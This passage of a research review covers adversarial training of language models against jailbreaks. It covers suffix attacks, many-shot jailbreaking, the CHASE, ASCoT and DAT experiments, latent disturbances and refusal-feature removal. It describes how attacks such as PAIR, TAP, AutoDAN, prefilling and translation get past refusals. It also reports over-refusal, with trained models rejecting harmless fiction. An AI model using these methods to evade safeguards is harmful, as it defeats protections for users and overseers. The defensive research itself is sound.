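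Fu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Vicuna and Qwen2.5, using BEAST instead of GCG as the training attack. Training on 30-token suffixes reduced attack success from nearly 100% to around 20%, and the correlations with the ratio were again strong. The result therefore does not depend on GCG, though the same team ran both experiments. Fu and Wang later extended the theory to disturbances of a model's embeddings, but they used only 20-token suffix attacks, so they did not test length again.

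### What shorter suffixes save, and what training costs

Training Vicuna took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. Training times for the other models were similar. Making suffixes ten times longer only roughly doubled the training time, so using short ones saves a modest amount of time at this scale. Above 20 tokens, each additional ten added about 2.2 hours. If that rate continued, training on the full 120 tokens would take about 36 hours, or 2.6 times as long as training on 20. A developer with a large budget could afford that, though each suffix might also need a longer search to be useful.

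Adversarial training made the models less useful. The researchers had another language model compare the models' answers to ordinary requests with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The trained models won about half or more of these comparisons, but fewer than before training. Roughly matching Davinci003 is a low standard now, and the comparison was not designed to detect over-refusal.

### When extra length is not the problem

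Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that do not add a suffix. One, DeepInception, wraps the request in a fixed role-playing scenario. It succeeded 76% of the time against the original Vicuna, 39% after training on 5-token suffixes, 15% after 10 tokens, and never after 20 or more. Against Qwen2.5, its success rate fell from 89% to zero at every training length.

PAIR was harder to stop. It uses one language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language and another to judge the results, and it tries again for up to ten rounds. After training, its success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% against Vicuna, and from 71% to between 17% and 26% against Qwen2.5. Training on suffixes therefore gave some protection against attacks in ordinary language, but the protection did not steadily improve with longer suffixes. Among the trained Vicuna models, PAIR succeeded most often against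 the one trained on the longest suffixes, 50 tokens.

A prompt in ordinary language can also gain strength from length. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. Earlier research by Anil and colleagues found that the model's resistance falls smoothly as the number of examples n grows. If p is the probability of the harmful answer, then

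−log p = C · n^(−α)

Training could raise C, which sets the level of resistance, or reduce α, which sets how fast resistance falls. Raising C only delays the attacker, who would need four times as many examples if C doubled and α were ½. If training reduced α to zero, adding examples would no longer help the attacker.

Earlier research suggested that training mainly changes C. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that it can also change α. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks containing 8 or more examples, followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations. After training, the decline became flatter on one set of harmful questions. It disappeared on two other sets and on prompts designed to make the model insult the user. Attacks with 48 examples worked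 well on the original model but almost never worked on the trained one. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original did.

This is encouraging, but the training attacks were as long as the test attacks, with up to 49 examples for harmful questions and 65 for insults, while the tests stopped at 48. For the set of questions on which resistance still declined, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an attacker would need about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times as much text as the model could read in their set-up. That estimate extends the fitted line to more than five times the length of the longest attack they tried, and an attacker could try an attack that long on a model that accepts longer prompts.

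## Does the protection extend to new kinds of jailbreak?

Language models trained on one kind of jailbreak usually resist new examples of that kind very well. Their resistance to other kinds ranges from strong to almost none, depending heavily on what researchers count as a new kind. Fu and colleagues' models resisted much longer adversarial suffixes than those in their training, but PAIR, an attack that rewords requests in ordinary language, still succeeded against some of them about half the time. Influenza vaccines have a similar weakness. Ferrets vaccinated against H1N1 had only partial protection against H3N2.

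### What makes a jailbreak new?

A jailbreak is a new kind if it relies on a trick that was missing from the training attacks. If it uses a familiar trick to request something different, it is a new instance of a known kind. Deciding whether two tricks are different is the hard part.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formally defines foreseen and unforeseen attacks on images. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of an image x that the attacker may use during training, and T(x) the set that a later attacker may use. The later attacker is foreseen if T(x) lies inside S(x), and unforeseen if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more. By this definition, an attack of size 16/255 on a network trained at 8/255 is unforeseen, even though it differs only in size. An attacker who rotates the image instead of adjusting its pixels fits neither category, because neither set contains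 the other.

In early work on images, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reported that existing defences gave little protection against kinds of distortion that the networks had not trained on. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) offered a partial remedy by training networks against a much wider set of changes, meant to include every change too subtle for people to notice. When attackers could choose among five kinds of attack not used in training, these networks were more than twice as accurate as the next best. In terms of the formal definition, this training enlarged S(x) until it covered much of what other attackers do.

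Nobody can write down such a set for language, because people can reword, translate or encode a harmful request, or put it in a fictional setting, without changing its meaning. Researchers therefore draw the boundary in other ways, and some of their tests are much easier than others.

The easiest test keeps the jailbreak method and changes only the request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports that training one small model on PAIR prompts cut the success rate of PAIR prompts for other requests from 31.6% to zero.

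A harder test varies the trick itself. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, trained a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model. They gave it one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, along with about 1,000 machine-written imitations of each. The filter reduced attack success by 99.6% when the same strategies carried new requests, and by 93.6% when attackers used unseen variants of the strategies. The drop in protection is small, but the share of the original successes that still got through was about 16 times as large. The variants were also fairly close to the originals. For example, for a strategy that encodes requests, the filter was trained on two simple codes and tested on Morse code.

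Other researchers separate attacks by structure. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence trained on prompts that wrapped extra text around a harmful request and tested on prompts that reworded the request. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) groups attacks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, while others put the request in a form that safety training barely covered, such as a code. Under this grouping, two prompts that look nothing alike may be the same kind of attack.

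The answer can depend on what counts as a new kind of jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a basic technique a primitive, a combination of primitives a composite, and a fully specified composite a variant. They collected 67 primitives, which can produce more than 100 million variants. An attacker could therefore use a new variant every time without inventing a new primitive. They also note that developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts, but the mechanism behind a prompt still works in a new version.

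The word "unknown" can also be misleading. In *Adversarial Tuning*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2024) aim to defend against unknown jailbreaks, such as optimised prompts and automatically written ones. But the first stage of their training generates optimised suffixes and the second uses a language model to refine prompts, so a test with those attacks mostly measures resistance to new instances of the kinds of attack already used in training.

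### The same training on two sets of attacks

An experiment in *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much the boundary matters. The researchers trained two copies of the same model with the same procedure but different jailbreaks, then tested both on the same five attacks.

For the first set of jailbreaks, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4 to rewrite harmful requests. They gave this attacker no examples of jailbreaks. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each rewrite's score was a rating of how convincing and specific a harmful answer it obtained, multiplied by a rating of how well that answer served the original request. Multiplying the ratings kept the attacker from scoring well by making the request harmless. The attacker came to rely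 on fictional scenes, invented personas, hypothetical questions and academic settings.

Markasserithodi and colleagues collected about 800 rewrites that had succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added about 800 plain harmful requests. In the first stage of defensive training, they rewarded the model for refusing, with a bonus for refusals that gave reasons and pointed towards safe information. The model then refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. In the second stage, they trained it directly on its best refusals, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary questions.

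They then repeated both stages with stored PAIR attacks in place of the rewrites. The tests used 100 harmful requests from each of two collections, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. Besides PAIR, the attacks were:

- TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites
- AutoDAN, which repeatedly mutates prompts and keeps the better ones
- PAP, which uses persuasion techniques from psychology
- translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic

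Markasserithodi and colleagues measured harm with the StrongREJECT score:

score = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, while c and s rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 and a fully convincing, specific answer scores 1.

| Attack | Test set | Before training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
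|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.195 | 0.565 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.310 |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.434 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.128 |
| PAP | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.241 |
| PAP | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.298 |
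| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.115 |
| Average | Both | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

The average harm score fell by 43.2% with the CHASE rewrites and by 28.6% with the PAIR attacks. These are relative reductions, not percentage-point drops in attack success.

The averages also understate the difference, because they include PAIR, which was not a new attack for the model trained on it. Without PAIR, the average score fell by about 51% for the model trained on CHASE rewrites and by 9% for the model trained on PAIR. A developer who tested the PAIR-trained model only on PAIR would have thought it well protected.

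The results don't divide neatly by attack family. Markasserithodi and colleagues class PAIR and TAP together as attacks that refine a prompt based on the target's answers, yet training on PAIR barely helped against TAP. They suggest that PAIR remained difficult for the CHASE-trained model because PAIR adapts to refusals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since TAP also adapts and its scores fell by about half.

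Even PAIR is harder to resist when it generates new prompts than when stored ones are reused. In a standard test, stored PAIR prompts never succeeded against the CHASE-trained model. When the researchers used PAIR to generate new prompts, the model refused only 15% of the BeaverTails requests and 11% of the JailbreakBench ones. The JailbreakBench refusal rate was no better than before training, so the lower score on that benchmark came entirely from less convincing or less specific answers.

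Training can also weaken a model's existing protection against translated requests. After CHASE training, the model refused 77% of translated JailbreakBench requests, down from 92%. The harm score almost tripled, though it remained low, and it rose by a similar amount after training on PAIR.

### What the CHASE model learned to refuse

The model's mistakes on harmless requests hint at what it had learned. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe questions from XSTest, which are written to resemble unsafe ones. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those set in a harmless context such as a game or story. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of usefulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

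It had apparently learned to treat fiction as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues regard this as an acceptable drawback, since real jailbreaks often use fictional framing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats the same behaviour as a problem for testing, because a system can appear resistant by rejecting anything that looks like a jailbreak, including benign requests.

Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that their attacker found basic techniques that many jailbreaks share. They ran the comparison with PAIR partly to rule out a simpler explanation, that any varied set of attacks would have worked as well. But PAIR's attacks all come from a single algorithm and are probably less varied than the CHASE rewrites, so the comparison doesn't rule that explanation out. A better control would be a mixture of published jailbreaks as varied as the CHASE rewrites.

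The test requests may not have been entirely new either. One appendix lists BeaverTails as the only source of the attacker's training requests, but another also lists JailbreakBench, which supplied half of the test. Any overlap would be in the requests rather than the kinds of attack, so it would not explain why the CHASE-trained model also did much better than the other model on BeaverTails.

### Breaking jailbreaks into skills

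In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas et al. hypothesize that most new jailbreaks recombine techniques from old ones, and they look for those shared techniques directly. For example, two separately published attacks both make a harmful request look like academic work.

They collected jailbreaks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated system compared each original request with its jailbreak version and listed the skills used to change one into the other, which produced 16,901 entries. Many described nearly the same thing, so Dabas et al. compressed them by dictionary learning. This method looks for a small set of basic elements that can approximate every entry as a weighted sum:

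s ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Here s is a list of numbers that represents one skill, each d is a primitive in the dictionary, and most of the weights w are zero. The finished dictionary had about 397 primitives, and a language model wrote a readable name and description for each.

To test the hypothesis, they built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to describe skills from later attacks. Each later skill needed only about five to seven primitives on average. The descriptions improved as they added more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off, which suggests that fewer and fewer attacks brought anything new.

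A split by date has an advantage over a split by family because no one has to judge which attacks are alike. It also resembles the situation of a developer, who can learn from past attacks but must defend against future ones. But a more recent attack may not use a new idea, and the later attacks in this collection span only about three months.

Describing an attack afterwards is also much easier than anticipating it. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five of the 397 primitives, so a flexible enough dictionary might describe almost any prompt. The hypothesis matters more to developers if training on old skills protects a model against later attacks.

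Dabas et al. tested this with Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). They rewrote harmful requests using combinations of primitives, such as asking for computer code and appealing to an authority, and trained models to respond safely. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Zephyr (7 billion), this reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks more than the alternative defences did. It also protected against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker spreads a request over several messages. Over-refusal stayed low. The trained model resisted most of the attack families better than o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

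Two further experiments help explain the result. Training on more of the primitives improved protection, but adding data without adding skills was not enough. Models also needed practice on several skills at once, because practice on single skills left them vulnerable to more elaborate attacks.

### How far is this like a subunit vaccine?

ASCoT uses selected parts of jailbreaks, much as a subunit vaccine uses selected antigens. Both are meant to prepare the model or immune system for anything that contains those parts.

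The hepatitis B vaccine can rely on one protein because the virus always carries a version of it. A jailbreak does not have to use any particular skill, and an attacker can drop a skill that stops working. Covering a broad range of skills is therefore more important for ASCoT than broad coverage is for a vaccine against a stable virus.

Immunologists can also check whether antibodies against a protein stop the virus from infecting cells. The skills in the dictionary, however, come from descriptions of how prompts differ, and an accurate description may not identify what made the model comply. The 1960s RSV vaccine had a similar flaw because it contained the right protein in the wrong shape.

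Another difference is that ASCoT trains the model on combinations of skills, whereas a vaccine with several antigens mainly produces a separate response to each. The combinations matter because a model may refuse a request that appeals to authority and another that asks for code, but still answer one that does both. The comparison with subunit vaccines explains why training on parts of an attack might help, but it gives no reason to expect that training on each part separately will be enough.

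### Covering more of ordinary language

Some jailbreaks take little skill. Earlier researchers found that a model might refuse a request but answer it when it was rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training misses such cases because it starts from too few prompts.

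Adversarial training can leave a model open to new jailbreaks for two reasons. The developer's search may fail to find the worst change to a training prompt. The training prompts may also cover too little of the language that people use, so even a perfect search around each prompt would miss a simple rephrasing unlike any of them.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses the second problem by working backwards from harmful answers. Most language models write from left to right, so they are good at producing an answer to a prompt but not a prompt to fit an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so Hu and colleagues gave one the beginning of a compliant answer and had it fill in prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 prompts, tested them on the model they wanted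 to protect, and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600 training prompts.

They combined these prompts with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches for harmful disturbances to a prompt's embeddings. The full objective is

min_θ E[ max_δ L_adv(x + δ, y) ] + λ · L_KL

E is the average over harmful answers y and generated prompts x that fit them, and δ is the disturbance. L_adv falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely and a refusal more likely. L_KL penalises the model for changing its responses to ordinary requests, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

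Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in size, the average loss on real prompts differs from the average on generated prompts by at most 2Mε, where ε measures how far the generated prompts are from the real ones that lead to the same answers. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, the gap is at most 0.2. But they assume a limit on ε instead of measuring ε, and keeping only the 16 most harmful prompts out of 1,000 changes the distribution the theorem describes. The theorem also applies to prompts as they naturally occur, while an attacker can search for rare ones.

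The tests used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a prompt with random changes such as scrambled words and odd capitals, and the repeated request submits the same plain question 1,000 times. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the five attacks worked.

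| Training method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
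| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Circuit breakers redirect a model's internal processing when the model begins to produce harmful content. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, which has 14 billion parameters, at least one attack worked for 18% of behaviours after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from its results on the inpainting attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. On the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as MixAT and CAT. DAT and the version without CAT had therefore trained on this kind of attack, though not on the requests used in the test, while the other defences faced a new kind of attack. The same imbalance would appear if PAIR were the strongest attack in a test of the PAIR-trained model from CHASE.

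None of the five attacks translates the request or systematically puts it in the past tense, so the results do not show that better coverage fixes the failures that prompted the research. Inpainting is still a serious test, because its prompts transferred well between models and broke every older defence. Hu and colleagues have shown that developers can train against it. On this Llama model, their method reduced helpfulness about as much as CAT did, and both cut the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered from 66.0% to 46.4%.

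### Why does protection spread?

These experiments suggest several reasons why training might protect against unfamiliar attacks. The unfamiliar attacks may share components with the training examples, the examples may be varied enough for the protection to extend to new attacks, or the supposedly new attacks may overlap with the old ones. Training may also strengthen refusal in general, whatever attacks it includes.

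There is some evidence that training on a greater variety of attacks helps. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the share of inpainting attacks stopped rose from 46% to 78%. But the quality of the prompts mattered as much as the number. At equal levels of helpfulness, training on the 16 most harmful prompts for each behaviour stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, while training on the 16 least harmful stopped 39%, less than the 46% stopped by training on a single effective prompt.

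An attack's success rate is a less reliable guide to its usefulness when developers choose between different kinds of attack. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) put examples of attacks and refusals in Llama 3's prompt, without training the model, and measured how much each kind of example helped. Role-play had never succeeded against the undefended model, yet it was the second most useful of the ten kinds. Optimised suffixes had succeeded most often, 62% of the time, but ranked seventh. Their scores were close, though, with role-play at 0.890 and optimised suffixes at 0.846 on a scale from 0 to 1.

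More kinds can even be worse than fewer. In another experiment, on a model called Ministral 3, random pairs of attack kinds gave an average score of 0.62 and random sets of four gave 0.53. Zhou and colleagues tried only five random sets of each size, so the drop could be due to chance. The best four they found scored 0.94, which suggests that the choice of attacks matters more than the number. For models that monitor other models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied training data consistently improved detection of some unfamiliar failures but had little or even a negative effect on detection of others.

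Two studies give some support to the idea that training can strengthen a model against jailbreaks in general, including kinds it hasn't practised on. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) left a model's parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on that turns parts of its internal processing up or down. One experiment used only 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, the latter split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. This raised the share of attacks that the model OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43% to 92%, although six of the nine kinds of attack in the test were missing from the training data. So few examples are unlikely to have covered many separate techniques. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), a model was trained only on unlabelled prompts, with a reward for confident answers, and then resisted 19 of 20 kinds of jailbreak more than 99% of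 the time.

But these tests may have been fairly easy. Without the defence, three other models that Obidov and colleagues tested already rejected between 62% and 87% of the attacks. The CHASE comparison is strong evidence that general strengthening isn't the whole explanation, because both models trained on the same plain requests. If training on those requests were enough, the PAIR-trained model should have done much better against TAP and PAP.

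That leaves shared components and overlap, which are partly the same explanation. Suppose a CHASE rewrite and a PAP prompt both present a request as academic research. A supporter of the skills hypothesis would call this a shared component, while a sceptic would say the test attack was not really new. They would agree about why the model refused, but they might disagree about how it would respond to an attack that uses an unfamiliar skill. The skills hypothesis predicts that such attacks will be rare. Developers could measure how much an unfamiliar skill matters by leaving one skill out of training and then testing the model on attacks that depend on it.

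The closest existing evidence is not encouraging. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) describes small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a jailbreak will succeed. When the researchers left one of ten kinds of attack out of the classifiers' training data, accuracy on that kind was typically below 70% on average and often worse than guessing. Successful jailbreaks therefore do not all affect a model's activations in the same way, although a model could still learn to refuse them for a common reason.

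*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct failure with jailbreaks that leave a text unfinished for the model to continue. After researchers trained a model to refuse three categories of unfinished text, it became more vulnerable to most of the other categories. All of these attacks relied on the same basic trick, so training against some attacks does not guarantee protection against others, even when they share a component.

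## Can disturbing a model's internal activations stand in for real jailbreaks?

A developer who trains a model on jailbreaks, or on skills taken from them, has to collect or generate prompts that work. The developer can instead change the model's internal activations until it behaves as if a jailbreak had succeeded, then train it to refuse anyway. Models trained this way resist many written jailbreaks they never practised on, and the training needs far less computation than a search over tokens. But the protection varies widely between kinds of jailbreak, and even between different research teams' tests of the same method.

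### What the disturbance changes

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token of a prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). Each layer adjusts every token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, and the adjusted lists are the hidden activations. By the later layers, the last token's list carries information about the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict how the answer begins.

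A written jailbreak can affect the answer only by changing the model's internal activations. Developers can change these activations directly, using a gradient to find the small change that would most increase the chance of a harmful answer.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a typical procedure that starts with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a harmless answer. The developers add a disturbance to the embeddings and to the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. Over 16 gradient steps, they adjust the disturbance to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, keeping its size below 6.0. They then hold the disturbance fixed and adjust the model's parameters to counter its effect, so that the model answers safely despite it. They repeat this for 500 training steps, searching for new disturbances as the model changes. After training,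 the model runs without any disturbance.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Let f_θ(x) be the activations that the early layers compute from a prompt x, and let g_θ be the rest of the model, which turns activations into an output. Untargeted latent adversarial training has the objective

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y) ]

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the disturbance δ moved from the input to a hidden layer. The attacker tries to make the correct output y less likely, without aiming for any particular wrong output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* because they wanted to protect against failures that developers cannot describe in advance.

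In the targeted version, the attacker looks for the disturbance that makes one particular harmful answer ỹ most likely:

δ* = argmin_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), ỹ)

With δ* in place, the trainer then makes a refusal more likely and ỹ less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied this to jailbreaks in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They disturbed the activations at four layers spread through the network, only at the positions of the prompt's tokens, and set a separate limit on the size of the disturbance at each layer.

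Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, disturbed only the embeddings, before the first layer. Hu and colleagues later built on this method, CAT. If e(x) stands for the prompt's embeddings, it minimises the average of

−log p(y | e(x) + δ*) + log p(ỹ | e(x) + δ*) − log p(y′ | x′)

Here δ* makes ỹ as likely as possible without moving any token's embedding by more than ε. The first term rewards refusing, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third rewards a helpful answer y′ to an ordinary prompt x′. A variant called CAPO replaces the third term with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original probabilities.

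### Weaker than a prompt, and stronger

A chatbot user cannot change the model's activations directly, and Casper and colleagues say they are not defending against an attacker who can. They use disturbances because searching for them may reach states that no known prompt produces but a future jailbreak will. However, training on states that no prompt can produce could be wasted.

An embedding disturbance is smaller than most changes of wording. Xhonneux and colleagues limited it to 5–10% of the average embedding length. If two embeddings have length 1 and lie at right angles, they are √2, or about 1.4, apart, so swapping one token for the other moves the embedding 14 to 28 times as far as the limit. But a disturbance can go in any direction and shift every token of the prompt at once, while a person editing text can only swap in embeddings from the model's table.

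An adversarial suffix also adds new tokens, while a disturbance only shifts the activations of existing ones. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a model that resisted every permitted disturbance could still fail against a suffix. Experiments are needed to determine whether resistance to one leads to resistance to the other.

### The 2024 experiments

Casper and colleagues tested a photograph classifier against 18 kinds of attack missing from its training. Disturbing activations during training improved the best available trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack 68% more than disturbing pixels did. Training on disturbed pixels made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. The researchers also tested a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, using attacks written by people. Disturbing a hidden layer of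 this classifier was only 1.1% better than disturbing the embeddings. With some settings, both kinds of training made a language model more likely to respond to a backdoor the researchers had planted.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with disturbances to both the embeddings and deeper layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Attack success rates fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG, from 8.9% to 3.3% for PAIR, and from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The combined method also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training alone did nearly as well against GCG, reducing its success rate to 3.9%, but raised PAIR's to 14.3%.

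The Llama 3 experiment cannot show how much the deeper disturbances added, because it did not include a version with only the embeddings disturbed. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that untargeted disturbances gave much less protection against some attacks, and they could still jailbreak their best Llama 3 models by hand.

On Llama 2, they compared their method with R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes. Their method did at least as well on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

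Xhonneux and colleagues reported a similar speedup. One update to Mistral's parameters took 26 minutes with R2D2 and about three seconds with CAT. The table gives the attack success rates they measured before and after CAT on 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

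| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

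Protection carried over well to suffix attacks but unreliably to PAIR's attacks, which are written in ordinary language. CAPO reduced PAIR's success rate to 7.5% on Mistral and zero on Phi-3-mini, though the Mistral model then answered only about 64% of the harmless requests.

Training on real suffixes had a similar drawback. A model trained with R2D2 answered 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but would answer a harmful request phrased as a polite question, apparently because the training requests were nearly all commands.

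The disturbances themselves protected Gemma. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without them, the model became no more robust. Disturbances from one gradient step protected it about as well as those from ten, without the collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers.

### Removing the refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), use a disturbance that needs no search. Earlier researchers had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. To find it at a given layer, Yu and colleagues subtract one average from another:

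r = (average activations for harmful requests) − (average activations for harmless requests)

They call r the refusal feature. To remove it from a request's activations h, they compute

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + m

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and m is the average amount of the feature in harmless requests. The model then has trouble telling that the request is harmful.

Yu and colleagues give evidence that real jailbreaks do something similar. In three chat models, they measured the changes in activations caused by successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human authors. All four kinds shifted the activations in a direction roughly opposite to r, much more closely than chance would explain. When the researchers reset the feature to its normal value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This shows that most of these jailbreaks needed the shift to work, even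 if they also changed other things.

In refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the model learns to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature is removed from its activations on some of them, so it has to rely on other signs of harm. Yu and colleagues recalculate r every four training steps because it shifts as the model changes. They leave out m during training to save time.

The table compares methods on Llama 3, averaging the verdicts of three automatic judges. The last attack removes the refusal feature while the model is in use. The final column lists the number of forward and backward passes through the network; ordinary training needs one of each.

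| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal feature removed | Passes (forward / backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT does best in the third column because its model was trained on that attack, so the column is more informative about the other methods. A model can be trained on thousands of harmful disturbances and still fail against a simple one of a different kind, so covering enough kinds of attack is a problem for internal disturbances as well as for prompts.

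Yu and colleagues also describe removing the feature as close to the worst possible disturbance, because it ranked highly against 99 random ones. This is weak evidence, since random changes are usually far from the worst case. CAT and latent adversarial training, which do search for bad disturbances, protected better against GCG.

### Simulating many jailbroken states

Targeted attacks aim at a fixed answer and ReFAT removes a single feature, so both train the model on a narrow range of failures. Researchers have looked for more variety using an idea from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 project. Its author learned vectors that, when added at an early layer, changed later activations as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. Some of the vectors overrode the model's safety training.

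*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) uses such vectors to simulate jailbroken activations. The method is "zero-shot", meaning it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It starts with the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and pushes them in varied directions to imitate successful jailbreaks. Training alternates between finding simulated activations that the defence handles badly and teaching the defence to move them back towards refusal, while leaving ordinary requests alone. Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak. However, training changes only a small mechanism that adjusts activations while the model is in use, not the model itself, so switching the mechanism off removes the protection.

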